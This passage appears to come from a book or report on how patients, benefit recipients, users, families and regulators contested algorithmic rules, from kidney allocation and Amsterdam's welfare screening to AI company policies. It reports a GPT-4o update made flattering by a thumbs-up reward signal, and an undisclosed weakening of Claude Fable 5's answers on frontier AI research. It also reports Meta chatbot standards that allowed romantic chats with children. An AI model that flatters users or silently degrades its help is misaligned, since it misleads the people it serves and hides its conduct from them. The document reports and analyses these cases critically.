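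When the experts noticed that the judge had scored an answer differently from how they would have, they reworded criteria. But they couldn't rerun the judge to test the new wording, and they made only minor edits. One of them suggested a way to change a phrase, look at the new score and repeat. With a tool like that, the fourteen-year-old's mother could find out within a minute whether a judge counts "look after yourself" as a suggestion to see a doctor. Someone would have to build the tool for her, but she wouldn't need to know how it works.

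Szymanski and colleagues studied one team and one university, and Szymanski was a member of the team, so other projects may go better or worse. Unlike crowdworkers, the experts were paid by the hour and trusted the institution. Several said they would have been less willing to help a commercial company. Even so, some worried about where their knowledge would end up. One consultant described giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might one day do the same job.

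The developers regained control after the workshops. The experts found it tedious to read whole conversations and justify a rating for each criterion, so the developers did the rating themselves, confident that they had learned how the experts would judge. They also adjusted the AI judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones.

The developers then began to question any criterion on which nearly every answer scored perfectly, because it couldn't help them tell two models apart. This makes sense if the scores are only used to compare models, but the team also used them to decide how to refine the chatbot. If every version of a chatbot tells a starving teenager to see a doctor, a criterion that checks for this advice looks useless, but a team that drops it won't notice if the next version stops giving that advice.

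## Objecting to a public agency's system: kidney allocation and welfare checks

Public agencies often have less freedom to ignore the public's views than companies that ask for opinions on their chatbots. A law may require an agency to publish a rule and take comments on it, and elected politicians have to defend the result. In the United States, patients helped change the aim of the formula that ranks people for donated kidneys. In Amsterdam, a council that included benefit recipients advised the city to abandon its screening system for welfare applications. The city did so twenty months later, after spending much of that time trying to improve the system.

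### Whose turn, or whose years

People whose kidneys fail need either a transplant or dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood for about twelve hours a week. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, had four dialysis machines and far more patients than he could treat. Doctors decided which patients were medically suitable, and a committee of laypeople, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose among them. David Robinson, co-founder of the technology and civil rights group Upturn, tells the story in his book *Voices in the Code* (2022). In a Russell Sage Foundation interview, *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he says the public disliked the committee because it had no clear rules and seemed to favour men with families to support.

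In the early 1970s, Congress ended the need to choose which patients got dialysis by paying for everyone's. The need to choose returned in the 1980s, when a new drug made it possible to transplant kidneys between strangers. A 1984 law called for a national computer system to match organs with patients by medical criteria, and let the public comment on those criteria. But medical criteria can't settle who gets each kidney, because many patients could benefit from it.

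The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which a non-profit called UNOS runs under a government contract, sets the formula. By the early 2000s, the formula ranked adults mainly by time on the waiting list. OPTN/UNOS's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) acknowledges that the system had no agreed central goal. Kidneys likely to last for decades often went to people with only a few years to live, while some young patients had to rejoin the list because the kidneys they got soon wore out.

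The network began a review in 2003, and by 2007 its kidney committee had an objective to propose, which was to gain as many years of life as possible from the available kidneys. For each patient, statisticians would estimate

life years gained = expected survival with this kidney − expected survival on dialysis,

counting a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year because patients report a lower quality of life on it. In the network's example, half of 55-year-old candidates with diabetes would live at least 4.0 years on dialysis and at least 7.6 years after a transplant. The gain is 3.6 years before the adjustment for quality of life. For all but the lower-quality kidneys, the patient with the largest gain would come first.

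The committee presented this plan in Dallas on 8 February 2007. According to *Kidney Allocation and Age* (2007), about 200 people came and another 150 joined by phone or online. Robinson described the meeting in a talk for Data & Society, a research institute. The first speaker who was neither a physician nor a PhD was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles. He had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. Grawe had known for years that he would need a transplant and had taken good care of himself. Under the plan, the longer he made his own kidneys last, the lower he would rank when they failed. His daughters, who had inherited the disease, faced the same penalty.

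Grawe needed to know only that the formula maximised life years. The rest of his argument came from living with the disease. He couldn't have said how many people would lose out. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a separate organisation that analyses the system, estimated this by simulating the proposed rules. It projected that the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. Robinson thinks the clarity of this projection led the committees to reject the plan. Patients' groups also didn't have to hire their own statisticians, because everyone was arguing from the same published figures.

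### Seven years of compromise

The committee dropped the pure version of the plan after Dallas, but it took several more years to give up on life years altogether.

| Plan | Aim | Projected share of transplants for people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Gain as many life years as possible | Down by about half |
| 2008 | Balance life years gained against years already spent on dialysis | From 50% to 38% |
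| 2011 | Give the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, and match the rest by age | From 57% to 46% |

The 2008 plan gave each patient a score for each kidney. Let *L* be the life years gained, *T* the patient's years on dialysis, and *D* a measure of the kidney's quality that runs from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. Then

score = 0.8 × *L* × (1 − *D*) + *T* × (0.8 × *D* + 0.2),

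plus up to 4 points for patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys.

Suppose the 55-year-old who would gain 3.6 years has been on dialysis for six years, and a hypothetical younger patient who would gain 12 years has been on dialysis for one. For the worst kidney, only dialysis time counts, so the older man wins by 6 points to 1. For the best kidney, he loses by 4.1 to 9.8. There, a life year gained counts four times as much as a year on dialysis, so he would need almost 34 more years on dialysis than the younger patient to tie. The committee had listened to older patients, but mostly about how to allocate the kidneys that younger patients wanted least.

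The committee wrote that the formula measured health, not age itself. That was the intention, but age was one of the inputs, and the projections showed who would lose. They also showed that the plan would add about 3,400 life years in its first year, a 7% increase, and raise African American patients' share of transplants from 32.5% to 37.7%.

Accounts differ on why the network abandoned life years. Robinson stresses that people found the idea unfair. In its 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, the network itself (OPTN) attributed the decision to complexity. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals worried that they couldn't keep everyone's medical tests up to date. Transplant surgeons had doubts too. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, Freeman, Matas and colleagues set out their professional society's view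 that the measure "raised many questions". The decision probably needed both public objections like Grawe's and these practical problems.

Some of the technical choices in the calculation were as political as the headline one. The committee tried counting survival over periods from 10 to 30 years. Shorter periods favoured patients who were doing badly on dialysis, and longer ones favoured patients with many years ahead of them. Britain's formula for allocating livers seems to have erred in the opposite direction from the 2007 kidney plan. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that it leaves some younger patients with apparently no chance of a transplant, however ill they are, and they trace this to technical decisions that looked minor.

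In 2011 the committee tried a simpler plan. The best fifth of kidneys would go first to the patients with the longest expected survival, and the others to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The projected effects, published in American Medical News (2011), were still unfavourable to people over 50. A transplant recipient named McMaster called the plan "the right thing to do", even though it would remove any chance of getting one of the best kidneys if McMaster needed a second transplant (Living Donors Online, *Under kidney transplant proposal, younger patients would get the best organs*).

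The committee dropped age matching for legal reasons, although many experts had considered it fairer than ignoring age altogether. KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients* quotes the committee's chair, John Friedewald, as saying the Department of Justice had warned that age matching could be illegal discrimination.

The network published its final proposal in September 2012, after more than fifty simulations, and the new formula took effect on 4 December 2014. It kept the priority for the best fifth of kidneys. Age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant determine which adults qualify. The survival estimate based on these facts is rough. Given two patients, it correctly identifies the one who will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the committee used it only to separate the top fifth of patients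 from everyone else. The other kidneys still go mainly to those who have waited longest, with extra priority for patients who are hard to match. OPTN/UNOS's *Kidney Proposal FAQ* assured people aged 50 and over, who made up more than 60% of the list, that they would keep broad access.

So the new objective was still to take turns, but with an exception for the kidneys and patients likely to last longest. Waiting time also now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if the patient joined the list much later, and this less prominent change may have mattered as much. The old rule had favored people whose doctors put them on the list early. Robinson reports that the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014.

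### What the kidney patients had going for them

The redesign took eleven years. Robinson says a fifth of dialysis patients die within their first year, so many people who needed a better rule in 2003 died before there was one. He argues that some of the time was useful, because people changed their minds as they listened to one another. In a podcast for the Princeton Alumni Weekly, he compares the process to a machine that polishes stones by tumbling them together. Nobody got everything they wanted, but most could tolerate the result.

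The patients also had advantages that are rare elsewhere. The network's bylaws reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families, so some of the people who approve the formula have a personal stake in it. The system depends on strangers' willingness to donate, which gives its managers a reason to care whether the public thinks it is fair. People on dialysis also spend hours every week among medical staff, and one activist Robinson interviewed was a patient of one of the doctors making the policy.

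Publishing everything was not enough to make the formula understandable. Robinson, who trained as a lawyer, worked through thousands of pages of records. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), he also interviewed ten experts and found that a few minutes with someone who knew the system could change his view of it. Patients who wanted to argue about the formula's details would have needed the same help.

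Even so, Robinson found hardly any discussion of geographic borders in the records of the ten-year consultation. The network offered most kidneys first within the zone where the donor had died, and typical waiting times in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient on that side of the border. Less than a week later, the network replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital.

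Later the network's data scientists asked Robinson how many decimal places a patient's score should have. He took it for a technical question until he saw that, with enough decimal places, a medically meaningless difference can decide who gets an organ. The scientists thought it would be more honest to admit to a coin toss. The public can't form a view on this kind of question until someone notices it. More such questions will come up, because OPTN (2025) describes another redesign that is still in progress.

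### Amsterdam asks its benefit recipients

Amsterdam had a good reason to change how it checked welfare applications. Caseworkers decided which ones looked suspicious enough to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. During an investigation, investigators could demand bank records or arrive at someone's home unannounced, and payments could be late. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model trained on about 3,400 past investigations, to take over the decision about which applications to investigate.

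The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the journalists several versions of its welfare model. They found that Amsterdam had followed nearly every recommendation for responsible AI. It chose a type of model that people can inspect, tested for bias and consulted outside experts. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

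It also consulted the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and interest-group representatives who advised the city on welfare. In late 2021 the Smart Check team explained the model's purpose, data and bias tests to the council and answered questions. Two more meetings followed. Council members distrusted the system from the start. Anke van der Vliet, who helped found the group Women on Welfare in the 1970s, says they wanted to know whether it would help or harm them.

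In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Goelzer (2024) summarised its reasons in *Slimme Check*, written for the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam. The council thought it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of risk. It thought the city was using a disproportionate amount of personal data, given how few applications were irregular. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

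The members needed no engineering knowledge for any of this, but they did need the list of variables, which the city gave them, and enough explanation to understand what it was for. The developers responded by removing age and other variables that might introduce bias, which left 15, and then carried on with the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who later managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have approved the system, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about welfare. He may be right, but the council's argument about proportionality was also about numbers.

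### Working out what is proportionate

The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which is about 30 out of 1,000. Suppose a tool catches 60% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Applications | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful | 30 | 18 |
| Honest | 970 | 97 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 |

Only 18 of the 115 flagged applicants, or 16%, have made a wrongful claim. The city investigates 97 honest people to find those 18, and it misses 12 other applicants who have made wrongful claims. It also processes the personal data of all 1,000 applicants, or about 56 people for each wrongful claim it finds.

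A tool that caught more of the wrongful claims would not help much. If it caught all 30, honest people would still make up 97 of the 127 flagged. The 10% rate at which it flags honest applicants matters most, because there are so many more of them. That rate would have to fall below 2% before half the people the tool flagged had made wrongful claims.

The city could reply that this imaginary tool is about five times as good as chance, since it would expect to find only three or four wrongful claims if it picked 115 applicants at random. The council could answer that the tool still leaves 97 people under suspicion. The fairer comparison is with caseworkers, but to make it, both sides would need to know how many honest people caseworkers flag.

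The other reply is that 3% is the wrong figure. It refers to fraud, but Smart Check looked for applications with significant errors, which are more common. Suppose 15% of applications contain such an error. With the same two rates, the tool would flag 175 people, just over half of them (90) correctly. Its results look better only because flagging someone who misunderstood a form now counts as a success.

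So the council's argument depends on what the city was trying to find. If it was looking for fraud, most of the people under suspicion would be honest. If it was looking for mistakes, the council could have asked why a mistake required an investigator rather than a phone call. A member who knew to ask for the target variable could have challenged either answer with no math beyond multiplication.

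### Two accounts of one pilot

In the city's first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

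The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data so that errors by applicants with non-Western nationalities counted less and errors by Western applicants counted more. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

Hans de Zwart thought this correction missed the point. He was a former gym teacher who had run the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, and he had advised the city informally on its AI systems for nearly two years. He warned in a letter that a model can treat a group fairly on average and still be unfair to people within it. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch applicants and 10% of migrants. The migrant figure could be the average of 5% for men and 15% for women, if there are equal numbers of each. The city could check for differences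 between men and women too, but the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain districts, and each smaller group would provide less data to check.

De Zwart also doubted that a government should be allowed to use records of past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. No amount of testing could answer this objection. The competing definitions of fairness that trouble designers hardly matter to someone who holds it, because even a perfectly balanced model would still judge people by their records.

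The pilot began in April 2023. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and a caseworker reviewed the same ones. The two published accounts differ on how well the model performed.

| | Journalists' account | City's account |
|---|---|---|
| Finding applications worth investigating | No better than caseworkers | Apparently better than the old method |
| Number flagged | More people flagged, not fewer | Fewer false positives |
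| Bias | Now against women and Dutch nationals | Inconclusive |

The accounts can't both be right about performance unless they used different comparisons. For example, a model might flag more people and still make fewer mistakes among them, but only if it found more of the real cases than caseworkers did, and the journalists found that it did not. They analyzed the model and data on how it evaluated real applicants. They also found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city confirmed it had never checked. Goelzer's short summary gives no figures. The journalists' account is therefore better supported, though the city's evaluators may have known more about how the pilot worked from day to day.

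The disagreement about bias is easier to explain, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for detecting it. If the pilot included 750 honest men and 750 honest women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12% of the women, the margin of error on that 2-point difference would be about 3.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The margin would be larger for smaller groups. The journalists could therefore accurately report a bias in the pilot's results while the city said it couldn't be sure that the model itself was biased.

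Residents who relied on the official register would have learned none of this. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. The entry still contains the claims that the model can judge better than staff which applications deserve investigation, and that it treats most groups more equally.

### Who stopped Smart Check

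In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition for continuing, and he could not say with certainty that Smart Check met it. He later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for defending a biased algorithm. The council discussed the evaluation early in 2024 and agreed with him on 17 April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

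Goelzer writes that citizen participation played a crucial role. It did change the model, and the Participation Council had warned about discrimination long before the pilot. The council's formal advice put that warning on the record, where politicians could find it, but the city kept building after receiving the advice in March 2022. Early in November 2023, just before the halt, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. The national childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in 2021, had also shown politicians how much damage a discriminatory algorithm could do.

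The council was right about what would happen, but the result of the bias test seems to have decided the matter. If the test had found no bias, the council would still have objected to processing everyone's data to catch a few people, and the city would almost certainly have carried on. Even after the poor results, de Koning and others on the team wanted another twelve months of testing.

Discrimination continued after the city stopped the model, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision", since many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to people. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why we hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on bias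 among its caseworkers, then postponed it several times.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the halt made the checks fair, but the council's members didn't think that. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the old process, she said the council had always pointed it out. The reply is weaker as a defence of Smart Check, because the pilot found bias in the model too and the city had other choices. It could have trained its caseworkers, checked fewer people or dealt with simple errors by phone. The project's most useful result was probably its measurement of human bias, which the city could act on without any model.

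### Being heard on the variables and on the system

Every kidney has to go to someone, so nobody in the kidney debate could propose having no allocation rule. Patients argued about the rule's objective instead, and won much of the argument. Amsterdam, by contrast, could have decided not to build Smart Check. The Participation Council asked it not to, but the city responded by removing variables from the system.

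Removing a variable appeals to an agency because it takes little effort, visibly improves the system, and lets officials report that they listened. It can also turn an objection to the whole system into design advice. The council had mentioned year of birth as one example of what was wrong with the project, and the developers deleted that variable but kept the project. A group in that position could object to the whole system in one letter and suggest improvements in another, so that the agency can't present adopting the suggestions as an answer to the objection.

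Timing contributed to the problem, because the city had been working on Smart Check for about two years before it approached the council. The elected city council heard about the project even later, in March 2023, only weeks before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing councillors rather than asking them. She thought the project's many protocols had hidden political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Any group that an agency invites to a presentation can ask at the first meeting whether the project can still be stopped, who would decide that, and what evidence would persuade them.

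Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also consulted people before it introduced a tool in 2016 that scores reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. It held public meetings and commissioned an outside ethics review. Critics worried that the tool would treat poverty as a sign of danger, because much of its data came from public services that poorer families use more. The county introduced the tool anyway and has since revised the model, but its central aim is still to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Removal depends partly on officials' decisions, so the score reflects their habits as well as parents' conduct. A parent could object to that without any training, but consulting people about how to use the score did little to reopen the choice of what it predicts.

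Formal power explains part of the difference. Patients and their families vote on the transplant network's board, while Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise. The council closed in 2024, though neither account of Smart Check connects its closure with the dispute. Since then, welfare applicants in the city have had one fewer place to ask why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply, a question de Zwart put to the journalists.

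## Pressing a company to change its rules

The alderman who stopped Smart Check had to answer to an elected council, but an AI company doesn't. People it hasn't asked for comments therefore need another way to make it respond when they want a rule changed. They can get the rule into the news, threaten to stop paying, sue, or persuade a government to act. In 2025 and 2026, people tried all of these on the largest developers. Most won something, though seldom everything they asked for.

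### Questions from a reporter

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" was more than 200 pages long and listed the chatbot answers that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. Reuters reported on a leaked copy in August 2025. One passage, quoted in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

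Anyone with a copy of that sentence could object to it without training. Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children within two weeks of Reuters asking about them, before the story ran. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". But according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. By calling the passages a mistake, Meta could drop them without explaining why so many senior people had approved them.

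Stone said Meta hadn't revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company wouldn't release the updated document. Outsiders could test whether a chatbot still flirted with a user who claimed to be fourteen. But Stone acknowledged that Meta enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently, so a chatbot that flirted wouldn't have proved that the standards still allowed it. The public next saw some of Meta's guidance in September, when Business Insider obtained a set of contractor guidelines through another leak.

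### Users who complained and users who paid

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In early May the company traced the flattery partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

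An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer by adding the main reward to *w* times a thumbs reward.

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 4 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 7.8 | 11.4 |

The frank answer scores higher until *w* passes 0.4, and above that the flattering answer does. A company can therefore produce a flattering model without anyone there wanting one, and outsiders can't see *w*. Users had supplied the ratings by approving pleasant answers one at a time, but many of them disliked the resulting model.

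OpenAI also disclosed that, before the launch, some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it had gone ahead because the measured results looked good. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to delay a release. Users could confirm the withdrawal by repeating their old questions, but had to take the explanation and the promise on trust.

Other users protested when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying they had lost a warmer companion or a better writing partner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore the older model for paying subscribers. OpenAI later explained that some users had needed more time to move their work to newer models and liked GPT-4o's conversational style.

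OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size that was hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested with much the same arguments as before, but OpenAI went ahead.

### Families in court

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They had found months of his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they had the kind of evidence that most challengers struggle to get. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

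OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks later. By October, it was describing a system that would predict whether a user was under 18 and give anyone identified as a minor a more protected version of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). In December, it added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec.

The Raines' lawyers also compared dated versions of OpenAI's published rules. Their amended complaint alleges that the company weakened its guidance on self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025. Making that argument requires understanding the published text and patiently comparing versions. It also gives companies a reason to publish less, because critics can't quote earlier rules that were kept private.

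The lawsuit probably sped up the teen protections, but it wasn't the only pressure. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and young people that September. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and presented the protections as part of its continuing safety work. Bereaved parents had also been suing Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, since 2024. That company was more open about its reasons when it announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

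A parent can open ChatGPT's settings and see that the controls exist, but she can't find out how often the age prediction mistakes a fourteen-year-old for an adult. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI has promised regular safety reports but hasn't committed to including that error rate. The protections haven't ended the dispute. Florida and eight other US states have sued OpenAI over alleged harm to young users, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with the researcher Caio Machado.

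### When to call the police

On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that the company's automated system had flagged her messages about gun violence and that about a dozen employees had reviewed them. The company did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

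That threshold, like the benefit office's 0.6, was a choice about which mistakes to risk. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes". The ministers didn't need a technical argument to press for changes. The Logic quotes the justice minister, Sean Fraser, as saying the government would make the changes itself if they were not "forthcoming very quickly".

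OpenAI replied two days after the meeting and sixteen days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that Canadians expected action and that "we heard that message loud and clear". She promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. She also wrote that OpenAI now used looser criteria, which did not require a user to mention a target, a means and a time, and that it would report the June account if it discovered it today.

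The ministers may not have caused this change, because O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked the company when it had made the changes and got no answer. If it made them before the shooting, the ministers didn't cause them, and OpenAI could have gone back over accounts it had banned under the stricter test. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar review in March. He wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). O'Leary's letter had not offered such a review.

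Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Days later, OpenAI set out its approach to violence in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* noted that the document did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), this was the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in the same US federal court, following 37 brought by families. The province wants to recover public costs, including the cost of replacing the school. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. The province's central argument extends a 1976 California ruling on a psychotherapist's duty to warn, which no court has yet applied to an AI company. OpenAI had not responded to the substance of any of the cases by then, and says they should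 be heard in British Columbia.

At the end of October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It also said it would limit the practical information about weapons that ChatGPT gives teenagers. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations with users who appear fixated on violence. As Rijo notes, OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to charges.

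Outsiders can't tell from the total number of referrals alone whether the looser criteria work. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts, 20 of which belong to people planning violence. Under a strict rule they refer 30 accounts to the police, including 12 of the dangerous ones. Under a looser rule they refer 200, including 17 of the dangerous ones. The looser rule catches five more dangerous people, but it also refers 183 harmless people instead of 18. A total like OpenAI's would be 200 whether 17 or 170 of those referrals were justified.

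People whom the company reports by mistake were not represented at the Ottawa meeting. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported for allegedly discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI may well have been right to report him, but a defendant in his position needs the whole conversation to argue otherwise.

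In the CIVICUS Lens interview, Machado proposes legislation that would set the threshold, require human review and give redress to people wrongly flagged. Canada has no binding AI law, so OpenAI can change its threshold again without anyone's approval. The company is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

### A regulator's list

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, announced on 8 October 2026 that ten developers had made or promised changes. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had legal and technical staff and could fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

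The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had spent two years supervising AI developers. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, explains that the ICO picked eleven companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. It secured data changes from ten of them, and paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the Grok chatbot.

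The changes mostly concern how companies handle personal data and explain what they do with it. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple has said it will add details about its training data and exclusion filters to its documents. Someone whose old forum posts ended up in a training set may now find it easier to learn why and to object, but she still has no influence over what the model learns to do with them.

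The announcement combines changes that companies have made with changes they have only promised, so counting ten successes would overstate the result. The ICO says it is monitoring progress. Anyone can check a privacy notice by reading it, but the companies' internal assessments of their safeguards are harder to see. The regulator also concedes that current training practices present "technical challenges" for complying with the law, and it is raising the problem with the government. In a review of its earlier work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, the ICO (2026) reports that it sometimes went further and got organisations to stop processing data until they could meet their legal obligations.

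### Two complaints about Claude

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage in which Anthropic said it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests related to developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems used to train them. Fable 5 would not tell users that it was giving them a weaker answer to these requests, although it did tell them when a less powerful model would answer a restricted request about cybersecurity or biology.

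Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access "in an under the table fashion" appalling. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

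Anthropic changed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that making a visible safeguard robust takes time because users can probe it for weaknesses. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few false positives. The company called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said that flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and warned that more harmless requests might trigger the safeguard while it refined the system.

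The critics' expertise helped them recognise what the passage covered. The limits would have been hard to discover by testing, since Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. But any customer could have made their main complaint, that a product should tell customers when it is holding back. The critics failed to get the restriction itself removed, as Willison wanted. Anthropic changed only the disclosure (The Next Web, 2026).

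Four months later Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude. The company said it was examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. Critics replied that the rule encourages people to treat machines as if they had feelings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026). Making this moral argument required no engineering knowledge, and engineers had no special authority to settle it.

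Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude took effect on 12 November as planned. Goa (2026) notes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research, so it doesn't affect most people who swear at Claude. Anthropic enforces the ban by letting Claude end the conversation, but publishes no figures on how often this happens. Outsiders can therefore read the rule but can't check whether Anthropic applies it only in extreme cases.

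The two disputes differed in more than the critics' expertise, so they don't show that Anthropic listens to experts and ignores users. The June critics included professional customers who could take their work to a competitor, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. It could also resolve much of their complaint by displaying a notice. People who reject the premise of the cruelty rule want Anthropic to repeal it, but keeping it would stop few of them from using Claude as they do now. Anthropic kept the underlying restriction in both cases.

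### What moved the companies

| Dispute | What people contested | Knowledge they used | Time to first concession | What they didn't get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's standards | Internal criteria for acceptable answers | Situation, reading | At most two weeks | The revised text |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Model behaviour, caused partly by reward criteria | Situation | Three days | A say in the reward criteria |
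| GPT-4o's withdrawal | Which models ChatGPT offers | Situation | About a day | Lasting access |
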